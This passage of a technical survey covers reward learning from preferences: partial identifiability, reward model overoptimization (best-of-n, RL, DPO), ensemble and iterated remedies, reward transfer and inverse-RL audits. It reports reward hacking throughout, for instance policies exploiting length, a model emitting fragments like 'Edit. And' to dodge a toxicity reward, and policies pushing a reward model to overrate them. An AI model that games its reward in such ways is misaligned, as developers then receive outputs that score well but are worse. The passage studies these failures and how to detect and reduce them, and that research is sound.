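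Developers can also learn more from each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among MultiPref's four annotators to estimate how strong each preference was, and trained a reward model to predict larger differences in reward for stronger preferences. Its accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 3 percentage points, and it matched the standard method with about 30% fewer pairs. Response times, which would have been cheaper to collect, didn't help. The gains from using agreement suggest that ordinary labels leave differences in reward poorly determined even for the responses they cover.

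### Is poor coverage partial identifiability?

The definitions from Skalse and colleagues support treating poor coverage as partial identifiability. Let $f(R)$ be the probability of each answer to the comparisons in a dataset, rather than to all possible comparisons. In the example with A, B and C, rewards of −3 and 5 for C then belong to the same equivalence class, because even unlimited labels on A and B would not separate them. The two rewards lead to very different policies, so the ambiguity fails the test for harmlessness. The Pong agent that never tried to score is another example of harmful ambiguity.

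One objection is that the class is large only because the dataset is small. The reference policy gives C a probability of 10%, so a developer who keeps sampling will soon find it. With unlimited new pairs as well as unlimited labels, the comparisons would eventually connect every response that the reference policy can produce, leaving only the offset for each prompt undetermined. Statisticians would call this an estimation problem, because the error disappears as the sample grows. In inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, watching an optimal robot in the same grid for longer does not remove the ambiguities.

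Poor coverage is partial identifiability in the exact sense if the set of pairs is fixed, and a shortage of data if the developer can keep collecting new pairs without limit. This distinction matters little in practice for rare responses, because covering them would take far more pairs than anyone collects. A response with a probability of one in a million would appear only about once in 500,000 pairs sampled for the same prompt.

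The distinction is more useful for choosing a remedy. New comparisons can reduce the ambiguity about C, but they can't separate a real preference for long answers from a shared bias toward them. Sampling from the partly trained policy finds the missing pairs efficiently, because it produces responses that the current reward model scores highly. But training on the new labels changes the policy again, so the developer may have to repeat the process.

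Developers also have to notice which comparisons are missing. The tendency to write lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment should be fairly easy to test by asking annotators to compare the same answer with and without list formatting. But a developer who collected new labels only where the reward models disagreed might never have requested that comparison, because the models all scored lists higher.

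## Overoptimization of a learned reward

A reward model's score for a response is the true reward plus an error. Choosing the highest-scoring response favors high true rewards but also positive errors, and the error in the chosen response tends to grow with the number of candidates. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, in which a developer samples n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

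Suppose the true rewards of responses to a prompt follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each response's score is its true reward plus an independent error drawn from the same curve. The highest-scoring of 100 responses will have an average score of 3.5, of which about 1.8 is true reward and the rest is error. Choosing by true reward would have given 2.5. The true reward is only half the score, but on average it still rises with every extra candidate.

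The true reward falls only if the reward model's errors are worse among the highest-scoring responses. For example, a reward model might be exactly right about 999 responses in 1,000 but give the remaining one a score of 10 when its true reward is −3.

| Candidates | Average score of the chosen response | Its average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
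| 1,000 | 7.5 | −0.7 |

Overoptimization begins where the last column stops rising. This reward model ranks about 99.8% of random pairs correctly, so a test on held-out comparisons would barely reveal the problem.

### A large model in place of people

Measuring the decline precisely requires true rewards for many responses, which would be expensive to collect from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher score as better. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the labels, optimized against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

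The gold score rose and then fell under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 candidates, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 candidates, the top answer was a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts were erratic, and among 30,000 candidates the top answer was a decent one about potholes. Averages over many prompts followed smooth curves.

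Gao and colleagues described these curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing among 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 5.9. With the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, the fitted formulas are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

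where each method has its own constants $a$ and $b$. The first constant describes the initial improvement, and the second describes how quickly it wears off.

The slope of the best-of-n curve is $a - 2bd$, so the curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.2, for example, the curve peaks at a distance of 2.5 with a gain of 1.25. That distance is a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 candidates. Halving $b$ doubles both the distance and the gain at the peak. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$.

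Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their gold scores peaked higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, while training on 8,000 different comparisons did.

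Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold score and to make it fall, so a KL budget that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may depend on their training settings.

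Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this finding rests on only two model sizes. It also cites work on other tasks in which more capable agents often earned higher proxy rewards but lower true rewards than weaker ones.

### A decline without human error

The gold model's labels contain no errors from misclicks, time pressure or inconsistency, and they match the ground truth because the gold model's scores define it. The gold score still fell, so overoptimization doesn't require annotator error.

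Ambiguity in the labels can't explain the best-of-n result either. Noiseless comparisons fix only the order of the responses, which is all that best-of-n sampling uses. If the gold model had labeled every possible pair, and the proxy had been flexible enough to fit the labels, best-of-n sampling would always have picked the sample with the highest gold score. The decline must come from comparisons missing from the 90,000 labels or from what a small proxy can't represent. The first is the coverage problem, which is partial identifiability when the set of pairs is fixed.

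Gao and colleagues explain the two constants with a classification of failures under Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once it becomes a target. In regressional failures, selection picks up ordinary noise along with quality, as in the example with two bell curves. Gao and colleagues think this reduces $a$. In extremal failures, optimization reaches responses unlike the training data, where the proxy's score no longer tracks quality. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy might learn to reward length and then give higher scores to answers far longer than any in the data. Gao and colleagues expect extremal failures to account for most of $b$, and therefore for the decline.

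"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" acknowledges that its setup leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the difference between what labels reward and what people want. It cites Armstrong and Mindermann's work on irrational agents for the harder forms of this problem. It also warns that its curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, an ability it considers its own models to lack.

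### How much improvement a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$, so a higher $p$ means that comparisons are useful for more prompts. Annotators compare $M$ pairs, chosen without knowing the rewards, and the policy then picks a suitable response while staying within a KL budget $K$. Its average gain in true reward over the reference policy satisfies

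$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The gain therefore grows at most as the square root of the KL budget or the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

For the KL budget:

1. The reference policy picks responses without knowing their rewards. The reward $R$ of its pick therefore follows the bell curve, and for any positive number $t$ the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$.
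2. A standard inequality limits how much an average can change when a policy moves by a KL divergence of $K$. Here it gives $t\Delta \le K + t^2\sigma^2/2$.
3. Dividing by $t$ and setting $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives the tightest limit, yields $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

For the data:

1. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which at most $2pM$ suit the prompt on average.
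2. The labels contain no information about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average.
3. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected maximum of about $2pM$ draws from the bell curve. A similar calculation shows that this is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.001$, about 600 of the compared responses suit a given prompt. The logarithm of 601 is 6.4, so the gain is at most 3.6 standard deviations. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit to only about 3.8, and raising it to 7.2 would take about 65 trillion comparisons. If the KL budget were 2, the limit would be 2 standard deviations, and extra data couldn't raise it.

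The formula also suggests that the KL budget for optimization should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the data therefore justifies about 0.7 more KL divergence, or roughly twice as many candidates in best-of-n sampling. This rule is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, which uses KL divergence less efficiently.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can achieve a gain of this order. If annotators compare every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, the labels reveal the full ranking, and the policy can pick the best suitable response. This guarantee requires $p\sqrt{2M}$ to be at least 4, or at least 8 million comparisons when $p$ is 0.001. The example has only 300,000 comparisons, so 3.6 standard deviations is only an upper limit there.

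Random label noise doesn't change the form of the result or the upper limit, but the achievable gain is multiplied by a smaller constant that depends on the size of the noise relative to the spread of rewards. Each response appears in many comparisons, so random mistakes average out when the policy ranks responses by how often they win.

The model doesn't include systematic bias, which doesn't average out with more labels. If a bias were independent of the true reward and varied as much, the response rated highest by the biased labels would have only 71% of the gain in true reward, however many labels there were. If the bias favored bad responses strongly enough, more data and more optimization would lower the true reward.

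The theorem doesn't predict the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Its ideal reward model scores each response at its expected reward given the labels, so a response that was never compared gets the average. With such a model, the true gain equals the predicted gain on average, so making the KL budget too large is wasteful but harmless. The decline requires a reward model that confidently extrapolates to responses the data don't cover.

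### Testing the law with a larger gold model

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and they recorded the highest average gold score its choices reached with any number of candidates.

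For the smallest proxy, these peaks closely followed the square root of the logarithm of $M$, which explained 99.2% of the variation. The square root of $M$ explained 80%, and $M$ itself explained 57%. The plain logarithm explained 99.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the best fit because the logarithm and its square root rise almost in proportion between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the larger proxies, the square root of the logarithm fit better than the plain logarithm when the labels had no noise.

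When the researchers drew noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The pattern still held, but the fit was slightly looser, and for the smallest proxy the plain logarithm now fitted marginally better.

The experiment gives strong evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The gold scores weren't quite bell-shaped, and each fit had a free intercept, so the fits tested the curve's shape but not its predicted limit. The researchers increased the data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. Adding more comparisons per prompt might have a different effect.

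### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar decline with direct preference optimization (DPO), even though DPO never searches for responses that a reward model scores highly. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each method.

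As the KL divergence grew, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones rose and then fell. With weak KL constraints, most models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. The largest deteriorated less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but so did a simple quadratic in $d$.

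People had labeled these comparisons and GPT-4 judged the results, so some of the decline could reflect differences between people's judgments and GPT-4's. Rafailov and colleagues therefore also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences of actions, and all three methods still moved probability to sequences that weren't in the data. Their explanation is that many policies minimize the loss equally well, including some that give most of the probability to responses nobody has judged. Song and colleagues' counterexample shows the same weakness.

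This is the coverage problem again, but it affects the policy more directly than in RLHF. A reward model's wrong score for an unseen response does no harm until a policy produces that response. In DPO the reward and the policy are the same object, so if the reward for an unseen response is arbitrary, the probability of producing that response is arbitrary too.

DPO tends to make both preferred and rejected responses less likely, and it can drive their probabilities toward zero, as *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) describes. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) treats this as a form of overoptimization and attributes it to the lack of normalization in DPO's implicit reward. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, however, summaries improved while the preferred responses were becoming less likely, and got worse only after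 those probabilities had fallen past a certain point. Some decline is expected, because developers usually start from a model already trained to imitate the preferred responses.

The models, especially the smaller ones, exploited length among other features. Penalizing length changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence but didn't prevent the decline, and may have made it worse. Lamparth and colleagues describe a general version of this problem, in which correcting one bias in a reward redirects optimization toward others. Their analysis also applies to DPO.

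### Cautious use of several reward models

When reward models disagree about a response, at least one of them must be wrong, so a developer can treat disagreement as a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five reward models on the same comparisons, giving each model different random starting values for its output layer and a different data order. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

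Suppose four of five reward models give response A a score of 3 and the fifth gives it 8, while all five give response B 3.5. A has the higher average, 4 against 3.5, so a policy trained on the average would exploit what may be the fifth model's mistake. The second rule uses the lowest score, so B ranks higher, with 3.5 against 3. The third rule subtracts half the variance from the average. A's variance is 4, so its score falls to 2, while B's stays at 3.5 because all five models agree.

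Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, and ran each test with accurate labels and again with 25% of the labels flipped. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, but the average did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with accurate labels and 75% with noisy ones.

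In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Combining them with a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which restricted the policy so much that its final score was lower.

The ensemble helped because its five models extrapolated differently from the same evidence. All five had learned from the same flipped labels, so the ensemble wasn't simply averaging the label noise away. The cautious rules can't correct errors that all the models share, such as those Eisenstein and colleagues found in their ensembles.

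### New rounds of comparisons

Developers can also collect comparisons of the trained policy's responses, retrain the reward model and repeat. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If $k$ rounds of reinforcement learning each cover an equal share of the distance $d$, the final gain is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 0.3$ and a distance of 10, the gain rises from 3.1 with one round to 7.3 with four. The calculation assumes that the distances add up and each new reward model is as reliable near the current policy as the first was near the starting policy.

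*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with small models and a gold model as the annotator. In the first round, the average gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even at high divergences. However, most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained.

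Wolf and colleagues found that training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, and that restarting the policy each round from the original fine-tuned model was safest. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once overoptimized, even though their reward models had improved.

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that repeated rounds of RLHF can themselves cause a failure they call alignment collapse. The policy produces the responses that the next reward model learns from, so each change to the policy also influences the reward model. Standard training ignores this effect and treats the current reward model as fixed. The policy moves toward responses that the reward model overrates, and by the time retraining corrects those scores, the policy has moved on to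 other overrated responses.

They calculated what a policy would maximize if it took its effect on the reward model into account. Its effective reward would be

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\ \mathcal I(x,y)\big\rangle,$$

where $r_\phi$ is the current reward model with parameters $\phi$. The vector $\mathcal I(x,y)$ describes how those parameters would change if the response had slightly more weight in the training data, and $\bar g$ is the direction of change that most increases the policy's average score. The second term is therefore positive for responses that would make the next reward model more generous to the policy.

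With accurate labels, this discourages the policy from corrupting the reward model, although it sounds like an incentive to do so. Training on an overrated response lowers its score, so a policy that accounts for future updates avoids it. In a simplified version of the correction for numerical ratings, the penalty is proportional to how much the reward model overrates the response. If the reward model scores one response at 5 when an annotator would give it 2, and the correction removes half the error, that response's effective reward is 3.5. An accurately rated response with a score of 4 then has the higher effective reward.

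Gauthier and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation where the policy searched a ten-dimensional space for the best point. Standard training approached the best point and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. But standard training also did well with a larger reward model, and it came close to the best point when the reward model kept learning from all past data. The drift in this simulation therefore depended on a reward model that was too small or retained too little from past data. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that keeping old comparisons helps.

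They also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters for 500 rounds, with another model as the annotator. On 817 truthfulness questions, the corrected version beat standard training in 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. However, this version used the annotator's preferences about every candidate response, which amounts to having extra labels. A practical version, which estimated the error from recent changes in the reward model, won only 55%, with 374 ties. Those results come from a single training run, so they are weak evidence that the correction would help in ordinary RLHF.

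### What each remedy changes

Some remedies improve the data, some change how the policy is optimized, and others change only how the reward model turns the same data into scores.

| Remedy | What it changes | Known limit |
|---|---|---|
| More comparisons | Data | Very slow returns |
| New comparisons in each round, added to the old ones | Data | Little gain after about three rounds in small models |
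| KL penalty, early stopping or fewer candidates | Optimization | Avoids the decline without raising the peak |
| Correcting for the policy's effect on the reward model | Optimization | Small benefit without extra labels |
| Cautious ensembles | Neither | Misses errors that all the models share |
| Larger reward model | Neither | Needs a larger pretrained model |

A tighter KL penalty helps once a policy has passed the peak of the true reward curve. Before then, it reduces the true reward, because the policy hasn't yet used everything the reward model learned. To locate the peak, a developer needs some measure of quality other than the proxy, such as new human judgments, because the decline doesn't show in the proxy's score.

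Larger reward models, and ensembles that score responses cautiously, can raise the peak in true reward without new labels because they better predict the reward of responses that the comparisons don't cover. Confirming those predictions requires evidence beyond the old labels, such as new comparisons.

None of these remedies corrects a bias that all annotators share. Removing every other error from the reward model would make the policy follow that bias more reliably.

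## Reusing and auditing a reward, where equivalence still matters

Training one policy in the setting that produced the data is the least demanding use of a learned reward. A robotics company may learn a reward in a simulator and then use it in a warehouse, and a developer may use one reward model to train several policies. An auditor may want to infer from a finished model what its training rewarded. Two rewards that are interchangeable for training one policy may not be so for any of these other uses.

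### When actions start to have different results

An expert's behavior depends on the average reward of each action, so redistributing reward among the states an action can lead to leaves the behavior unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that this becomes a serious problem when the dynamics change, meaning the probabilities of reaching each next state. Let $\tau_1$ be the dynamics in training and $\tau_2$ the dynamics afterwards. For any true reward $R_1$ and any function $L$ of states and actions, there is a reward $R_2$ that produces the same behavior as $R_1$ under $\tau_1$ but satisfies

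$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau_2(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,S')\big] = L(s,a)$$

for every state and action where the two dynamics differ. Since $L$ can be anything, the inferred reward can be arbitrarily wrong there.

Suppose an agent is in one of two states, green or red, and can either wait or press a button. Waiting leaves it where it is and earns 1. Pressing the button puts the agent in either state with equal probability and earns 4 for green and 0 for red. Both states offer the same choices, so the agent only has to compare average rewards, which are 2 for pressing and 1 for waiting. Then someone adjusts the button so that it leads to green 60% of the time.

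| Reward for green | Reward for red | Average for pressing at 50% | Average for pressing at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 492 | −488 | 2 | 100 |
| −508 | 512 | 2 | −100 |

All three rewards produce the same behavior with the original button. With the adjusted button, an agent trained on the third reward never presses it, although pressing is now better than before.

The proof generalizes this example. The two rewards must satisfy two equations, one for the old average and one for the new. Two different probability distributions are linearly independent, so the equations always have a solution.

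A smaller change in the dynamics can have the same effect if the rewards are larger in magnitude. At 51%, rewards of −5,098 and 5,102 would give an average of −100. A limit on the size of rewards therefore offers some protection. If every reward must lie between −10 and 10, the average for pressing is between 0.4 and 3.6 at 60%, and between 1.84 and 2.16 at 51%.

Skalse and Abate set no such limit. They prove that even if the dynamics change slightly in a single state, some reward that fits the old behavior is as far from the true one as their measure of distance allows. The same is true if the discount rate changes, unless actions never affect which state comes next.

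Skalse and colleagues caution that their theorem relies on rewards that can depend on the next state. If the reward can depend only on the current state and action, it cannot be redistributed across next states, and pressing the button has a single reward of 2. But this removes the ambiguity by assumption. If the agent's owner does care where the button leads, the observer will still use 2 when pressing is worth 2.4.

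### Demonstrations in more than one environment

Rewards that depend only on the state and action can still fail to transfer because of potential shaping. Suppose the center of the grid again has a potential of 2, so moving up into it from the middle of the bottom row earns 1.8 extra points. With a wall between the two squares, a robot that moves up stays where it is but still collects the 1.8 points. Moving up forever gives a return of 18, more than either corner offers. Demonstrations in the original grid can't reveal whether the reward includes this bonus, but a demonstration with the wall in place can.

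*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a learned reward "disentangled" if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics being considered. With limited data, it is more realistic to aim for a reward that produces a nearly optimal policy under each of them. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a transferable reward this way.

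Demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to learn such a reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) studies how to choose the environments in which to collect them. Its algorithm first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it collects them wherever they would add the most information relevant to transfer. The worst loss across the available environments then falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rounds. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

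The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's behavior has a known degree of randomness. It also extends to environments outside the available set, but with an error that more demonstrations from that set can't remove.

### Planning for every reward that fits

If no one can collect more data, a planner can at least avoid relying on an arbitrary choice among the remaining rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss:

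$$\min_{\pi} \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big[J^*(r) - J^{\pi}(r)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards that fit the data, $J^{\pi}(r)$ is the return of policy π in the new environment if $r$ is the true reward, and $J^*(r)$ is the best possible return.

In the example with the button at 60% and rewards limited to between −10 and 10, pressing is worth between 0.4 and 3.6 and waiting is worth 1. Always pressing can lose up to 0.6 points per step, and always waiting can lose up to 2.6. Pressing 81% of the time and otherwise waiting reduces the worst-case loss to 0.49. Without a limit on rewards, every policy's worst-case loss would be infinite.

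Lazzati and Metelli include planning in a new environment among the uses they define, but their algorithm handles a simpler one, estimating how much better one given policy is than another. In their illustration, a simulated person gives six pieces of feedback. Across the rewards that fit this feedback, the difference between two policies ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm reports the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82, and the true difference is 0.39.

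The feedback therefore didn't even determine which policy was better. An algorithm that picked any reward consistent with the feedback might have reported 1.02 with no warning. The robust approach measures and limits the damage the ambiguity could cause, but doesn't reduce the ambiguity itself.

### New policies trained on a finished reward model

A reward can also fail to transfer to a new policy in the same environment. In RLHF, researchers usually judge a reward model by the policy they trained with it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) instead froze finished reward models and used each one to train new policies from scratch.

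The researchers used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and generated the comparisons from the true reward with a Bradley–Terry model, so the data contained no human error. The original policy collected the clips for comparison as it learned. They varied its total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each amount of training, they learned ten reward models and trained five new policies on each model.

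More training made the original policy better and the new policies worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest this is because a highly trained policy produces mostly good clips. The reward model then learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but little about how to get from flailing to running. A new policy starts out flailing and needs that guidance, while the original policy no longer does.

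The problem is clearer in a simpler environment with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies rarely left that room, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer one, and some reward models gave high scores to places there. Some of the new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with a return near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging made little difference to the original policies, so the usual test would not have shown its benefit.

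Poor coverage causes these failures, even when the dynamics stay the same. McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward works only for the policy trained alongside it, the method has really learned a policy rather than a reward. The HalfCheetah result may not hold everywhere, because their tasks were simple and extra training of the original policy did not noticeably worsen the problem in the small environments. But training a new policy on the reward model is a useful test for developers who plan to reuse it, if they have an independent way to judge the new policy.

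### From chat to long agent tasks

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on comparisons of chat responses and then uses it to train an agent that runs commands and edits files over hundreds of steps. The theorem about changed dynamics doesn't apply directly, because a typical reward model scores a response given the text before it, so the reward depends on the state and action but not on the next state.

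Annotators may still judge a response by its consequences. Suppose a command that deletes temporary files is worth 2 points when it succeeds and −20 when it destroys someone's work. If annotators assume that it destroys work 5% of the time, they will value the command at 0.9. On a company's servers, where that might happen 20% of the time, the command is worth −2.4. A reward model that learned the annotators' average would still score it at 0.9.

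The offsets that are harmless in chat are a second problem for agents, because an agent's actions determine what text it sees next. For example, if the reward model gave too high a score to every response that follows an error message, the agent could learn to cause errors. For the same reason, Skalse and Abate's exception for the discount rate covers chat but not agents.

The most basic problem is that many of the agent's situations never occur in chat. Skalse and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible when two environments have very different reachable states, and that the learned reward then depends mostly on how the learning algorithm generalizes. A reward model built from a capable language model may well generalize sensibly from a description of a harmful command to the command itself, but this needs to be tested.

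Comparisons of complete agent runs would solve more of the problem than demonstrations. In the button example, comparing a run that landed on green with one that landed on red reveals that the two outcomes differ by 4 points, which watching an expert press the button does not. With unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole runs, the only remaining ambiguities are potential shaping and the rewards of steps that no run reached. True potential shaping depends on the state the agent actually reaches, so it preserves the optimal policies even if the dynamics change. The reward would therefore transfer to an environment with the same outcomes and different odds, but not necessarily to one with new tools and new kinds of outcomes.

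### Inferring what a model was trained to want

An auditor can apply IRL to a language model after RLHF by treating its responses as the expert's demonstrations. This is easier than inferring a person's reward, because the auditor knows roughly how training turns a reward into a policy. If training reached the best policy under the KL penalty, an auditor who knew β and the exact probability of every response could use the formula behind direct preference optimization to recover the reward, up to an offset for each prompt. In practice, training rarely reaches the exact optimum, and auditors work with a limited sample of responses and simplified reward models.

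Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to recover a range of plausible rewards instead of one. They first trained small language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward so that they could check the results. The audit then had four steps:

1. For each prompt, sample a continuation of about 20 tokens from the model before RLHF and another from the model after it.
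2. Treat the second as preferred to the first, with a Bradley–Terry model that allows for exceptions.
3. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the text's features, as computed by a frozen language model, and start with a bell curve centered on zero for each weight.
4. Update these curves with one fifth of the pairs at a time, using the result of each round as the starting point for the next.

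The log-determinant of the weights' covariance measures ambiguity, and it falls as the range of plausible weights shrinks. For the language model Llama-3.2-1B, it was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five sequential rounds. The inferred reward ordered about the same share of pairs correctly in both cases, 76% after one round and 75% after five.

This is weaker evidence of reduced ambiguity than it looks, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five parts. If both versions used the same pairs, the difference in their results came from approximating the update. If the single round used fewer pairs, the comparison mainly shows that more data narrow the estimate.

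The approximation can also hide the ambiguity the audit is supposed to find, because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose the less toxic text in every pair is also more polite by the same amount, so the data determine only the sum of the two weights. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1 and the data determine the sum to within about 0.1, each weight is still uncertain by about 0.7. The approximation would give about 0.1 for each.

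Bou and colleagues obtained better evidence from a practical test, in which they retrained the original model with the inferred rewards. With the reward from the first round, the model engaged in reward hacking, avoiding toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The additional data had therefore ruled out errors that mattered for retraining.

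The uncertainty estimates also helped identify unusual inputs. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward ranked an affected output above an unaffected one 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 55% to 58% for the toxicity classifier's score. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with distance from the training data, but this is less impressive because the variance of a weighted sum naturally grows as the features move away from their usual values.

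### Concentrating on the difficult pairs

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) give extra weight to pairs that the inferred reward orders wrongly or scores almost equally. One version of their method requires a larger score gap for these pairs than for others. They prove that this shrinks the set of rewards that satisfy all the requirements, and conclude that it reduces ambiguity.

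The proof doesn't show that the method rules out any ranking of responses. Suppose ordinary pairs need a gap of 1 and difficult pairs need a gap of 2. Any reward that gives every pair a gap of at least 1 meets the stricter requirement once doubled, and doubling doesn't change how it ranks responses. The set of allowed rewards can therefore shrink just by losing smaller multiples of rewards that remain in it. The stricter requirement can change which reward the algorithm finds, but it adds no evidence about the model.

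The experiments used several models with 135 million to 410 million parameters, and 20,000 pairs for each. In one test, training a model on the new method's reward reduced its toxicity to about 6%, compared with 9% for standard IRL's reward and 4% for the true reward.

The rewards themselves were not always more accurate. For Pythia-410M, the table shows each method's area under the ROC curve (AUC) and the inferred reward's distance from the true reward after adjusting for offset and scale. AUC measures how well the inferred reward separates the two classes of text. A distance of 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the maximum.

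| Method | AUC | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.89 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| Failure-aware, using true toxicity labels to find errors | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.63 to 0.67 |
| Failure-aware, using only the inferred reward's own scores | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.82 to 0.85 |

The last version was the furthest from the true reward in Patel and colleagues' figures, although they describe it as the most faithful. It did classify text slightly better. The version that reduced the distance used extra information from the toxicity labels, which an auditor of a model with an unknown objective would not have.

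### Looking for signs of reward hacking

An audit meant to find particular faults may not need to recover the exact reward. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that several rewards can explain the same policy. They look for one that explains how RLHF changed the model and helps identify reward hacking.

The method gives a reward network five responses to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the original model, and trains it to pick out the trained model's response. The probability of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. If the trained model's response scores 2 and the others score 0, the network picks it with probability 65%. Comparing only five responses avoids summing over every possible response, and any reward offset that depends only on the prompt cancels as usual.

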